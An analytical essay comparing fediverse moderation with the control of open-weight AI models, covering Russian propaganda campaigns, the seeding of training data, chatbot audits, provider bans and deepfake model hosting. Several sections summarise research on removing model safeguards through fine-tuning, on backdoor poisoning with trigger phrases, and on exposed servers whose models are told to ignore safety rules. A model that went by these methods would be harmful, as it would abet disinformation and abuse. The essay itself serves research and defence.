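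A propagandist can move to another server with very little effort. Members of a notorious server tend to stay because their friends and archive are there, so a block keeps working for years. The Portal Kombat accounts had no such ties. If other servers block one neglected server, whoever runs the accounts can open the next account on another.

When the campaign moved to the AT Protocol, it again chose open hosts that may have nobody monitoring them. On 5 December 2026, IFTAS advised the operators of such hosts to add a captcha, require invitations, review disposable email addresses, or close registration if they were not monitoring the service. The accounts may reach readers more easily there than on Mastodon because they do not need to follow each other first, though Bluesky can still hide them from most people on the network. IFTAS was still tracking the new accounts by hand and had not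 decided whether to add such hosts to its list of neglected servers.

### Copying and translation

Most of what the campaign spread was probably copied, although it is often discussed as a problem of AI-generated content. The Pravda sites republish other people's articles. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) says that the sites rely heavily on machine translation, which would explain how accounts could post in the local language of so many servers. If a language model did the translating, the result would count as AI-generated text even if a person wrote the original.

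The evidence about the accounts themselves is limited. CheckFirst refers cautiously to "seemingly AI-generated features". Posts that break off mid-sentence look more like long articles that a program cut to fit Mastodon's character limit than like the output of a language model, which usually finishes its sentences.

Another campaign left much clearer traces. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 propaganda websites and found that 50 had published parts of a user's instructions to a language model or of the model's replies. In one article, the model confirmed that it had followed an instruction to talk about Putin positively. In others, it introduced itself as an expert with over 30 years of experience. No comparable evidence has been found for the Portal Kombat accounts.

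An operator with a perfect text detector could therefore still have missed most of this campaign, because the detector would classify a Russian news agency's report in its original wording as human writing.

### Posts written for a crawler

Few people seem to read the Pravda sites, so researchers suspect that the articles are mainly meant for software. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in 2025 that the network's articles were probably flooding the training data of language models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". IFTAS now says that the social media accounts also exist for this purpose, spreading thousands of copies of each post to "overwhelm Large Language Models".

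Leaked files show that another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, did have such plans. InternetUA (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 files from the agency, which is under American, British and EU sanctions. They outline imitation encyclopedias and news sites meant to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 web pages for Germany alone. At least three of the encyclopedia-style sites went online before their hosting company blocked them.

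The Mastodon accounts also did things that make sense only for human readers, such as using a fake BBC profile, which makes no difference to a program that collects web pages. CheckFirst found the accounts advertising Max, a Russian state-backed messenger that requires a Russian phone number, which suggests that they were also trying to reach people in Russia. Getting material into AI training data may be one of several aims, but IFTAS has published no direct evidence of that aim.

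If the posts are meant to reach crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, hiding them from readers will not defeat that aim. When the operator of server B limits or blocks server A, B's members stop seeing the posts, but crawlers can still read them on A's public pages. Labeling the posts does not stop crawlers either. Only A's operator can delete the posts at the source or ask crawlers to stay away, and a neglected server has nobody to do this.

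### What reaches the training data

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network's websites in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in one monthly release of about 2 billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it, but they could be a large share of the pages about an obscure Ukrainian village.

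A page in the archive does not necessarily end up in a model. DFRLab gave the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an RT article about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. The article appeared in at least 17 of the archive's captures from 2023. But the same test recovered nothing from another Russian propaganda site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The test could not cover Pravda, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

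DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of up to 13 billion parameters. Those documents trained the models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, which is much easier than changing a model's output about a war that thousands of other sources cover.

Mass copying may be a poor way to influence training. Developers such as Meta remove duplicates before they train a model, so a thousand identical posts may count as one. Translated and shortened versions are harder to match, so they are more likely to remain in the training data.

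### Tests of chatbots

Chatbots can also pick up propaganda they weren't trained on when they search the web to answer a question. Tests of their answers mostly measure what they pick up from these searches, and the results vary greatly depending on the questions.

In March 2025, NewsGuard published an audit of leading chatbots and concluded that they repeated false claims from the Pravda network in about a third of their answers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises the audit for using unusual questions designed to get around safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

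The same paper reports its own test from April 2025, in which researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, several times and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but just four of these used the link to support the claim. Nearly all the links came in reply to very specific questions that hardly any reputable outlet had covered. The researchers call such topics "data voids" and consider them a better explanation than deliberate grooming.

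*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) also found little sign of the Pravda network. Of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine, 18% cited sources tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda. State-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

A newer test found much worse results because it asked only about data voids. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large to questions about contested or false claims. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of answers. Many of these answers included a warning or a named source, so the share that presented the claim as true is a more useful measure. That share was about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's.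 When asked eight times whether Russia had taken one Ukrainian village, Mistral gave answers ranging from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

These results do not contradict each other. Someone who asks an ordinary question about the war is unlikely to get Pravda's version, but someone who asks about an event that only Kremlin-aligned sites have reported may well get it. Data voids and grooming can also both be at work, since a propagandist can invent an event precisely because nobody else will have written about it. The four tests did not measure what the Mastodon accounts contributed, and they provide little evidence about the effects of training.

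### Filtering the copies

AI developers can address both routes. For web searches, GDI tested Claude with a list of 191 excluded sites. With the list, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim did not clearly change (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), possibly because other pages repeated the same story.

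*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed Pravda domains and other EU-sanctioned sites from its training data. They knew of no earlier model trained with such a filter. Filtering out whole domains works well for 88 websites that contain only propaganda, but on 180 Mastodon servers it would remove everything the real members had written along with the Portal Kombat accounts' posts.

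A developer could avoid this by filtering on text instead of domains. They could use CheckFirst's archive of 15 million articles, available by paid subscription, to search the training data for passages that match a Pravda article, whichever server the passages came from. A post cut off mid-sentence would still match the beginning of its source, but a new translation might not.

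## Where misuse of open-weight models can be stopped

AI developers can filter propaganda out of training data. A developer that runs a model on its own computers also receives every request and can stop serving someone who uses the model to write spam. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, anyone can copy them and run the model without the developer knowing.

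### What a developer loses on release

| Control | Model that runs only on the developer's computers | Model whose weights anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Cut a user off until he gets another account | Have no effect, because he needs no account |
| Usage logs | Let the developer see requests and replies | Stay on the user's computer, if he keeps any |
| Updates | Reach every user at once | Reach only people who install them |
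| Recall | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

Suppose a developer discovers that its image model readily produces sexual pictures of real people. If the model runs only on the developer's own machines, the developer can add a filter for all users the same day. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a safer version, but those who make such pictures have no reason to install it. Deleting the original from the developer's website prevents new downloads there but doesn't affect copies people already have.

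Copies also become hard to recognise. In November 2026 the chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warn that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into products that do not disclose its origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare this with the Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace, although that equipment was easier to find because it was installed on masts.

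### A campaign that its AI provider could ban

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes what a company can do when it still has these controls. Someone used Anthropic's model Claude to rewrite real news stories with a different political slant for each audience. The campaign published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the articles.

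To readers, each site looked like a small local newsroom, but Anthropic could see that the requests behind the articles all specified the same rigid format. The sites also shared infrastructure, and investigators connected them to a single Claude account, which they traced to an advertising agency in France. Anthropic banned the account and the organisation behind it, set up detection for similar behaviour and published signs that other companies could use to recognise the network.

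Most of the articles had attracted little attention, so Anthropic believes it stopped the campaign early. But almost nine thousand articles were already online, and banning the account did not delete them. The company acknowledges it cannot follow a campaign directly once the material leaves its service. It can report only the campaigns it found, so its cases do not show what share of misuse it catches.

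A banned user can also return. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other video models.

Logs can be useful even when AI does only a small part of the work. The investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with social media posts that users in Russia had generated with ChatGPT. The posts promoted a supposed research institute, so investigators examined its website. Of the 36 articles they sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. A text detector would probably have missed the copies, but OpenAI found them by following the trail from the ChatGPT accounts.

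### When the user has another model

A model's refusal does not necessarily stop a campaign. In October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). About two weeks later, the same person asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

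The user's other reports described teams that ran open-weight models on their own machines, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, and nothing shows which model, if any, produced the material about Takaichi. OpenAI learned that the campaign had launched only because the user came back for help editing his reports. If he had used a local model for that too, OpenAI would have known only about the plan it had refused to help with.

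The Russian campaign CopyCop seems to have stopped relying on Western AI companies. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, attributes more than 300 new websites to the campaign in roughly the first nine months of 2025. The company believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence. It also concludes that the campaign probably uses altered versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on its own servers.

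Several kinds of evidence together make a strong case that the campaign runs its own models. Some of its articles contained leftover remarks from a model, including one that its knowledge ended in January 2023. At a discussion in Moscow, Dougan complained that Western models were biased, mentioned an "uncensored" Llama and described asking the Russian news agency TASS for articles to train models on. A television interview showed a script on his screen that called a program for running models locally. The evidence for particular versions of Llama is weaker, because it rests partly on the January 2023 date, and models are often wrong about when their knowledge ends.

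Meta had no account to close, but the operators' independence came with lower-quality output. Recorded Future notes that altering a model to remove its restrictions can make it worse at following instructions, and some of CopyCop's published articles contained confused questions the model had generated about what format to use. Those mistakes helped expose the campaign, though newer open-weight models would probably make fewer of them.

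The models also did less to persuade people than the number of CopyCop websites suggests. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the campaign's own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. The rest republished rewritten news, which made them look established until the operators needed them. Sympathetic influencers spread the fabricated stories, which often reached real audiences.

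### Training and release

A developer can influence every copy of a model only before publishing the weights. It can filter the training data so that the model never learns certain things, or train the model to refuse harmful requests.

Neither measure works very well against spam and propaganda. A developer might filter out rare technical knowledge, but a model that can write an ordinary news story or product description can also write a slanted or deceptive one. The mrfr account's application to Kyle Kingsbury's server, for instance, was deceptive because of who submitted it and why, and its text contained nothing that a model should refuse to write. Filtering can keep a developer from accidentally training a model on Pravda's articles, and DFRLab expects future open-weight models to be the most likely to train on public web archives without rigorous filtering. But filtering cannot stop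 someone like Dougan from adding Russian state media afterwards.

Refusals can help with more blatant requests, such as one for a smear campaign against a named politician, as long as the model keeps refusing. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TamperBench* by applying nine methods of tampering separately to each of 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. For each pairing of model and method, they tried up to 40 settings and kept the most harmful version whose score on a general knowledge test had fallen by no more than 10%. They set that limit because an altered model that has lost most of its ability is not much use to a criminal, even if it answers everything.

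All 21 models failed at least one of the nine tests. The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied, and every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best. They also cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, while outside testers have found that the best defences last for several hundred steps.

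Defences designed against retraining may also miss attacks that do not involve it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that two known attacks of this kind got past such defences. The paper proposes additional training that makes one of them, as well as retraining, less successful. This makes an attack harder, but the attacker can try as often as he likes on his own machine and needs to succeed only once. The House committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from one of the most capable Chinese models costs a few thousand dollars, which would deter a casual prankster but hardly matter to an intelligence service.

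The tests measured refusals of plainly harmful requests, so the results may have little bearing on propaganda, which a model will often write without any tampering. Owners can also weaken safeguards accidentally. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work in which retraining a model for a harmless purpose made it less likely to refuse. An operator who adapts a model to her server's rules should therefore test it again before letting members use it.

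### Sites that host models

Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites, which can remove a model or ban the person who uploaded it. The two that matter most for deepfakes are Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind, and Civitai, which specialises in images.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", almost all of which made realistic pictures of a particular real person. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Most were small additions to an existing image model, and making one could take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

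The researchers also examined 2,083 deepfake models on the two sites more closely, and 96% depicted women. They found no sign that any of the people had consented. For ethical reasons they did not generate any pictures, so they judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy". The share used for sexual images could be much higher, since uploaders had good reason not to advertise that use.

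Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, but it still hosted almost 200 of the deepfake models. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people only on the site itself, so a model could stay if its sample pictures were not suggestive, whatever users made with it elsewhere. The researchers found no models for realistic pictures of children, a category that Civitai policed much more actively, which suggests that enforcement on a hosting site can work.

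The uploads were also concentrated enough for bans to make a difference. Of the 2,804 people who uploaded "Celebrity" models, 1,397 uploaded only one. The other 1,407 uploaded about 96% of the models, and one of them uploaded 975.

In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment companies and new laws. Users soon moved their models elsewhere, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes more than 5,000 that they reuploaded to Hugging Face.

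That is about one for every seven models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban may have made most of them harder to find. But the people who moved the models may well have started with the most popular. The ban also didn't remove the copies people had already downloaded. Each "Celebrity" model had been downloaded about 430 times on average, including some repeat downloads by the same person, and anyone with a copy could upload it again.

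Hosting sites face a harder decision about altered text models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identified 8,608 repositories of open-weight models that people had modified to weaken their safeguards. Unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% of unsafe test requests, some of which were for election disinformation, and modified models complied with far more. A spammer can download a modified model without knowing how to make one. But a moderator might also want a model that will discuss slurs and threats without refusing, and the host cannot tell from a download whether the user is a spammer or a moderator.

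### Companies that run models for others

People who cannot run a model themselves can pay a company to run it for them. How many people need to do this depends on the model's size. A model with 405 billion parameters, like the largest Llama 3.1, needs about 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it still needs about 200 gigabytes, far more than a home computer has. A model with 8 billion parameters, like those CopyCop probably used, needs 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 4 gigabytes at half a byte.

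A company that runs open-weight models for customers has much of the control that the developer gave up. It can log and filter requests, ban users and stop offering a model. Tensor.Art, which hosts and runs image models, attracted many of Civitai's users after the ban. In July 2025 it too restricted models, tools and posts that involved pornography or real celebrities, as described in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, but it called the measure temporary.

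Such companies can act only against their own customers, and some serve criminals deliberately. Cato Networks (2025), a security company, investigated an illicit service that had assembled several altered open-weight models, including one for writing without restrictions. Its customers needed neither powerful hardware nor an account with a legitimate company. Police can seize such a service's servers, but that can take many months, as the case of the hosting company Virtualine showed. A spammer who needs only a small model can run it at home.

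### Payment firms and app stores

Civitai tightened its rules in stages. It first stopped people from earning money with content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor still cut it off, and from 23 May 2025 users could no longer pay by card for new memberships or for Buzz, the site's currency, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports. Civitai banned models of real people that same month.

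Payment companies therefore achieved in weeks what complaints about the models had not achieved in two and a half years. But their power depends on the target's need for money. Civitai had a business to protect, while the people who made the models earned almost nothing from them. Hawkins and colleagues calculated that all the deepfake models together had received about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents per model. A volunteer who shares the same files for free has no card payments to lose, and neither does a campaign funded by an intelligence service.

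The pressure also falls on people who have done no harm. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes how payment firms' demands affected the game site Itch.io, and points out that they have long discriminated against sexual content and sex work. A government would have to pass a law to remove such material, and people could challenge that law in court. A game designer has far fewer ways to respond if she loses her income because a card company objects to the content.

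Apple and Google can limit access to apps that turn a photograph into a fake nude, because most people install phone apps only from the two companies' stores. Removing an app keeps it from casual users, such as teenagers who would never set up an image model themselves, but its makers can still offer the service through a website.

### The networks where the output appears

Moderators on social networks can act without knowing which model produced a post, or whether any model did. The Chinese user in the campaign against Takaichi reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days. The material OpenAI could still find had hardly any audience. No video on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108.

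Those results were fairly typical. According to the same user's reports, one unit made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. An official reported these figures to his superiors, so he had no obvious reason to understate them. But a threatening message needs to reach only one person, and the user also claimed that the harassment had driven some dissidents to post less or give up.

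Anthropic and OpenAI share the domains and accounts they discover campaigns using, sometimes before the campaigns have built an audience. Networks lose these warnings when a campaign switches to an open-weight model on a private server, so moderators have to start with the posts, which may be scattered across many servers on the fediverse.

### What the law can reach

Lawmakers have mostly targeted the sharing of intimate deepfakes. When Hawkins and colleagues reviewed the law in early 2025, Britain had banned sharing them and its government had announced plans to criminalize creating them too. In the United States, the Take It Down Act has since made publishing them a federal crime. Police can enforce such laws most easily against someone the victim knows, such as a classmate. They will have much more trouble with an anonymous stranger who made the picture on his own computer, or with Dougan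 in Moscow.

The EU's AI Act also places duties on developers, but it treats many open models more leniently. A company that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

The exemption from the documentation requirements does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights.

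A rough calculation shows how much this threshold leaves out. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token in the training data. Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23 operations.

That is about a fourteenth of the threshold, but the model was apparently good enough to fill hundreds of fake news sites. Lawmakers set the threshold with much more serious dangers in mind. Lowering it enough to cover every model that can write propaganda would burden universities and small companies, and wouldn't affect the copies people already have.

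### The argument over release

Supporters of open release usually ask about marginal risk, meaning how much harm a new model would add to what people can already do without it. For propaganda and spam, the added harm may often be very small. People copied most of the Portal Kombat posts, and CopyCop apparently managed with a small model. OpenAI also found that the use of AI did not determine how far a campaign spread. Some posts from a single generated batch received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, depending mainly on the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

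The argument is weaker for intimate deepfakes. People made fake nudes with Photoshop long before image models existed, but each picture took skill and time, and a model can produce any number. New models also seem to matter even when older ones are available. Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, had been public for two years when a newer one called Flux was released in August 2024. Uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped that month. Among the models that Hawkins and colleagues examined, deepfakes made up 29% of those based on Flux and only about 7% of those based on Stable Diffusion. Some people who used Flux for deepfakes would probably have used Stable Diffusion otherwise, so these figures do not measure how many extra deepfakes Flux caused, but it very likely caused some.

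The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can reverse the release. A developer that regrets publishing can do almost nothing, whereas waiting six months lets it learn more about how people misuse similar models and still publish. This favours waiting whenever the possible harm is serious and uncertain. The argument is much weaker if a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model, because waiting would then delay the benefits without preventing the harm.

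*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* lists three benefits of publishing a model's weights: people can adapt the model to their own needs, keep private data on their own machines and study how it works. Hossain and colleagues could test how well safeguards survive tampering only because developers had published the weights. DFRLab likewise used an open-weight model to look for memorised propaganda. Privacy matters most to the fediverse operators who would not send members' posts to an outside company. Downloaded weights cannot be recalled, which protects spammers but also lets a small server that already runs at a loss rely on a model without fearing that its supplier will raise the price or withdraw it.

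American companies choose open-weight models for similar reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee found that low cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best models were driving the adoption of Chinese ones. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which used Chinese models for ordinary business tasks such as customer assistance and programming. The committees worry mainly about security and dependence on China, along with the models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks.

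The committees recommend building American alternatives and keeping better track of which models companies are running, but they do not want to end open release. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. This might make American companies less dependent on China, but it would not make propaganda or deepfakes harder to produce. Spammers can download American models just as easily, and the model CopyCop apparently altered came from Meta.

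## What federated moderation shows about open-weight models

Fediverse operators had managed without a central authority for years before open-weight language models became common. Their experience may help predict which measures will work against the misuse of models that nobody can withdraw after release.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between the fediverse and open-weight models, so any lesson carried over from one to the other is an inference. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) comes closest. It treats the sites that host AI models as content moderators and compares them with social media in general. It finds that these sites often mix the methods of commercial platforms with those of volunteer communities, for instance by explaining individual decisions in public. According to the paper, public comment on general policies should remain possible as the sites grow,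 but open debate about every controversial decision probably won't.

It also appears that no one has publicly traced spam on a federated network to an open-weight model. In *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess*, Kyle Kingsbury strongly suspected that a language model wrote the applications and posts that reached his server and others. One post summarised a report on the interior design market as if it offered decorating tips, which suggests that a machine wrote it but does not show which model was used. IFTAS blames generative-AI agents for the Boom Protocol sign-ups but does not name a model.

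The most closely related source is a *New York Times* report from September 2026, which JamesWNeal (2026) quoted on Mastodon. American officials described influence campaigns in which AI agents backed by Chinese models did everything from creating fake accounts to coordinating their messages. In most cases, the people running the agents had turned off the safeguards. Safeguards are easiest to turn off in models whose weights have been downloaded, but the quoted passage does not say that these models were open-weight or that the accounts were on federated networks.

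The lack of traced cases is weak evidence that no cases exist. An operator can see a spammer's text and perhaps his internet address, but neither identifies his model, and if he runs it on his own computer, no AI company has logs of its use. Investigators linked the CopyCop websites to Llama largely because the campaign published stray model output and the man behind the campaign talked about his methods.

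### Truth Social and Mastodon's licence

The makers of Mastodon and the developers of open-weight models have given up control over who uses their work. Anyone can download a copy and run it, and the maker cannot switch it off. In October 2021, Mastodon's makers discovered how little influence they had left when people found a test version of Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, running on Mastodon's code with a different look. Its terms of service claimed the source code as the company's own.

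Mastodon's licence, the AGPLv3, lets anyone use the software, but anyone who runs it as a public service must give its users the source code, including any changes. Kühn (2021), who came up with this requirement almost twenty years earlier, explains in *Trump's Social Media Platform and the Affero General Public License (of Mastodon)* that the licence deliberately treats everyone equally, even people its authors dislike. Anyone who breaks the rules has 30 days to comply before permanently losing the right to use the software. *Trump's Truth Social Platform Accused of Violating AGPL* (2021) considers it unsurprising, given this grace period, that nobody had yet taken formal legal action.

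Eugen Rochko, Mastodon's founder, made clear in *Trump's new social media platform found using Mastodon code* (2021) that he would have preferred Truth Social not to use his work, but added that with free software "you give up the possibility of choosing who can and cannot use it". He could object only to the missing source code. On 26 October Mastodon sent a formal letter to Truth Social's chief legal officer, and by 9 December the site had posted a ZIP file of Mastodon's code. That seemed to satisfy the licence, so Truth Social could keep using the software.

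According to *Gab switches to Mastodon's code* (Rochko, 2019, later updated), Gab left its published code unchanged for seven months while it altered its site. It updated the code on the day it received a letter from Mastodon's lawyers, but the letter had no bearing on what Gab's members posted.

Developers of open-weight models often have even less leverage. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not require people to publish their changes. A developer could choose a licence that forbids spam and deepfakes, but to enforce it would need to find the person breaking it. That is harder with an anonymous spammer than with Truth Social, which had a legal department that could receive a letter.

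Developers still have some influence over people who don't change their settings. Most Pleroma servers used only the default policies, and a program for running AI models can likewise come with safe defaults. Mastodon's developers can also decide whom to associate with. They blocked Gab from the server they run and stopped recommending servers that do not commit to opposing racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia.

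### Exclusion protects the people who join in

Operators can protect their own members by cutting off an offender, but the offender can continue elsewhere. For example, IFTAS says the server whose domain the FBI seized in November 2026 was already invisible to the vast majority of people on the social web, yet it kept running until the seizure.

The same seems to hold for models. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it.

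The main objection is that exclusion can itself stop some offenders by taking away their audience. Colglazier and colleagues found that people on blocked servers posted about a fifth less afterwards. A spammer has more reason to give up than they did, because he earns nothing from messages that nobody sees. But people who trade illegal pictures among themselves do not need outsiders, so they can ignore being excluded.

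### Warnings need people who act on them

After months of publishing warnings about the Portal Kombat accounts, IFTAS estimated that only about 5% of servers had blocked the known sources. Many of the servers hosting the accounts had nobody reading warnings.

Counting the servers that act on a warning can understate how many people it protects. Suppose 1,000 operators receive a warning and only 50 act on it. If those 50 run large servers that together have 60% of all members, the warning has still protected most people. However, it has no effect on the accounts at their source.

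Operators may also have good reasons not to act. Moderators interviewed for *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) were cautious about shared blocklists because of false positives. They suggested category filters and collaborative voting, which might let them use the parts of a list they trust. IFTAS also found during the Boom Protocol attack that acting quickly does not always help.

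Warnings about models depend even more on whether the people who receive them act. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and another security company, examined computers that people had set up to run open-weight models and left open to the internet. About 48% had models compressed in the same format, so a flaw in how such models process text could affect a large share of these computers at once. If a developer warned about the flaw, only the owners who installed the fix would be protected.

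### Neglected computers as well as hostile ones

Abusers find unguarded servers quickly. In 2026 the Dutch group Post-X Society set up an open account host on the AT Protocol as a trap. The group's *BlueSky botnet buster* (2026) reports that 223 fake accounts registered in two months. The rate rose from about seven a week in early September to 53 a week in November.

Each of the accounts followed about 36 others, often the same ones, which made the accounts they followed look more popular than they were. In total, one small host produced roughly 8,000 false follows. The accounts published nothing, so an operator who waited for complaints about posts would never have received any.

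SentinelLABS and Censys found similar neglect among computers that run AI models. They searched for machines using Ollama, a program for running open-weight models at home or on a rented server. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the computer's owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 machines in 130 countries that were reachable from outside. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30% were in China, so no single government could require all the owners to secure them.

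A spammer who finds such a machine may be able to use its model for free while the owner pays for the electricity. If the machine is in a home, its traffic may also look like an ordinary person's. Nearly half of the machines advertised models that could operate other software as well as write text.

Very few of the owners looked hostile. At least 201 machines, or about 0.1%, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers could see only the instructions that machines exposed. The rest may mostly belong to people who do not know that strangers can access their machines, though the researchers did not investigate this.

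SentinelLABS measured how many machines a spammer could use, not how many anyone had misused, so these numbers do not show that neglected machines cause as much harm as hostile ones. A spammer also needs other people's servers more than other people's models. He needs an account somewhere to reach the fediverse, and a neglected server provides one, but he can run a small model on his own computer. The lesson is therefore well supported for servers but more doubtful for models.

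Neglect is easier to correct than hostility, because many owners would presumably close the opening if somebody told them about it. IFTAS is trying to contact the operators of hosts that the Portal Kombat accounts have joined. Doing the same for 175,000 machines would be much harder, and SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of up to 19% of them. But about 23,000 machines accounted for most of what the researchers observed, so the outreach could start with those. Large cloud companies hosted about a third of all the machines, and could warn their customers or disconnect them.

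### Who pays for the upkeep

Volunteers keep much of the fediverse running. Hof describes urgent work in October 2026 on a flaw in PHP, a programming language that some fediverse software uses, in the same month as the spam from hijacked accounts. Some servers, including Bonn.social, temporarily shut down. Hof argues that unpaid work is manageable if emergencies are rare, but that frequent ones would make it resemble a paid job with constant on-call duty. He also allows that this was a temporary cluster of emergencies and that automated checks may eventually make small projects safer.

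Roth and Lai found that federated platforms lacked a sustainable way to pay for safety work. Tech Policy Press' *Online Safety and the Great Decentralization* warns that if moderation cannot keep up with growth as a result, people will return to centralised services or move to commercial ones such as Threads.

However, volunteers have done some of the network's most effective work. Many volunteer operators had cut off the server in the FBI case long before the seizure. No study has compared similar servers with and without paid moderators, so the benefit of paying them is uncertain. The case for paid staff is strongest for defending against campaigns that change every few days, because this needs constant attention, while a block on a notorious domain keeps working without further effort.

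Funding would be harder to arrange for open-weight models. A company that sells access to a model can pay its abuse investigators out of subscriptions, but a free download brings in no such income and leaves investigators no customer records to start from. SentinelLABS recommends monitoring after release and coordinated responses to misuse, but does not say who should pay. The fediverse servers that gave IFTAS financial figures in 2026 were together about €48,000 a month short. An AI developer could easily cover that, although many server operators would probably refuse its money.

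### Where the likeness fails

A moderator can block a server because its messages carry a domain she can check. One entry in a list blocks every account on that server. A post written with Llama carries no comparable identifier, since whoever runs the model can often leave out any watermark. A spammer may also use several models, and unrelated people may use the same ones, so a denylist of models would have nothing reliable to match.

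Defederation also assumes that there is a connection to cut. If users on server A harass Ana's community, her operator can block A and the messages stop arriving. But suppose someone posts a fake nude picture of Carla, who has no account anywhere, on server A, and her colleagues open it in a browser. Neither she nor an operator acting for her has a connection they could cut to protect her.

Finally, the threat of a block has some force because most small servers would lose much of their purpose if nobody connected to them. An open-weight model, however, works just as well without any connection. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of the US government, which can run gpt-oss in classified facilities cut off from outside networks. The government needs no relationship with OpenAI and does not have to negotiate a usage policy.

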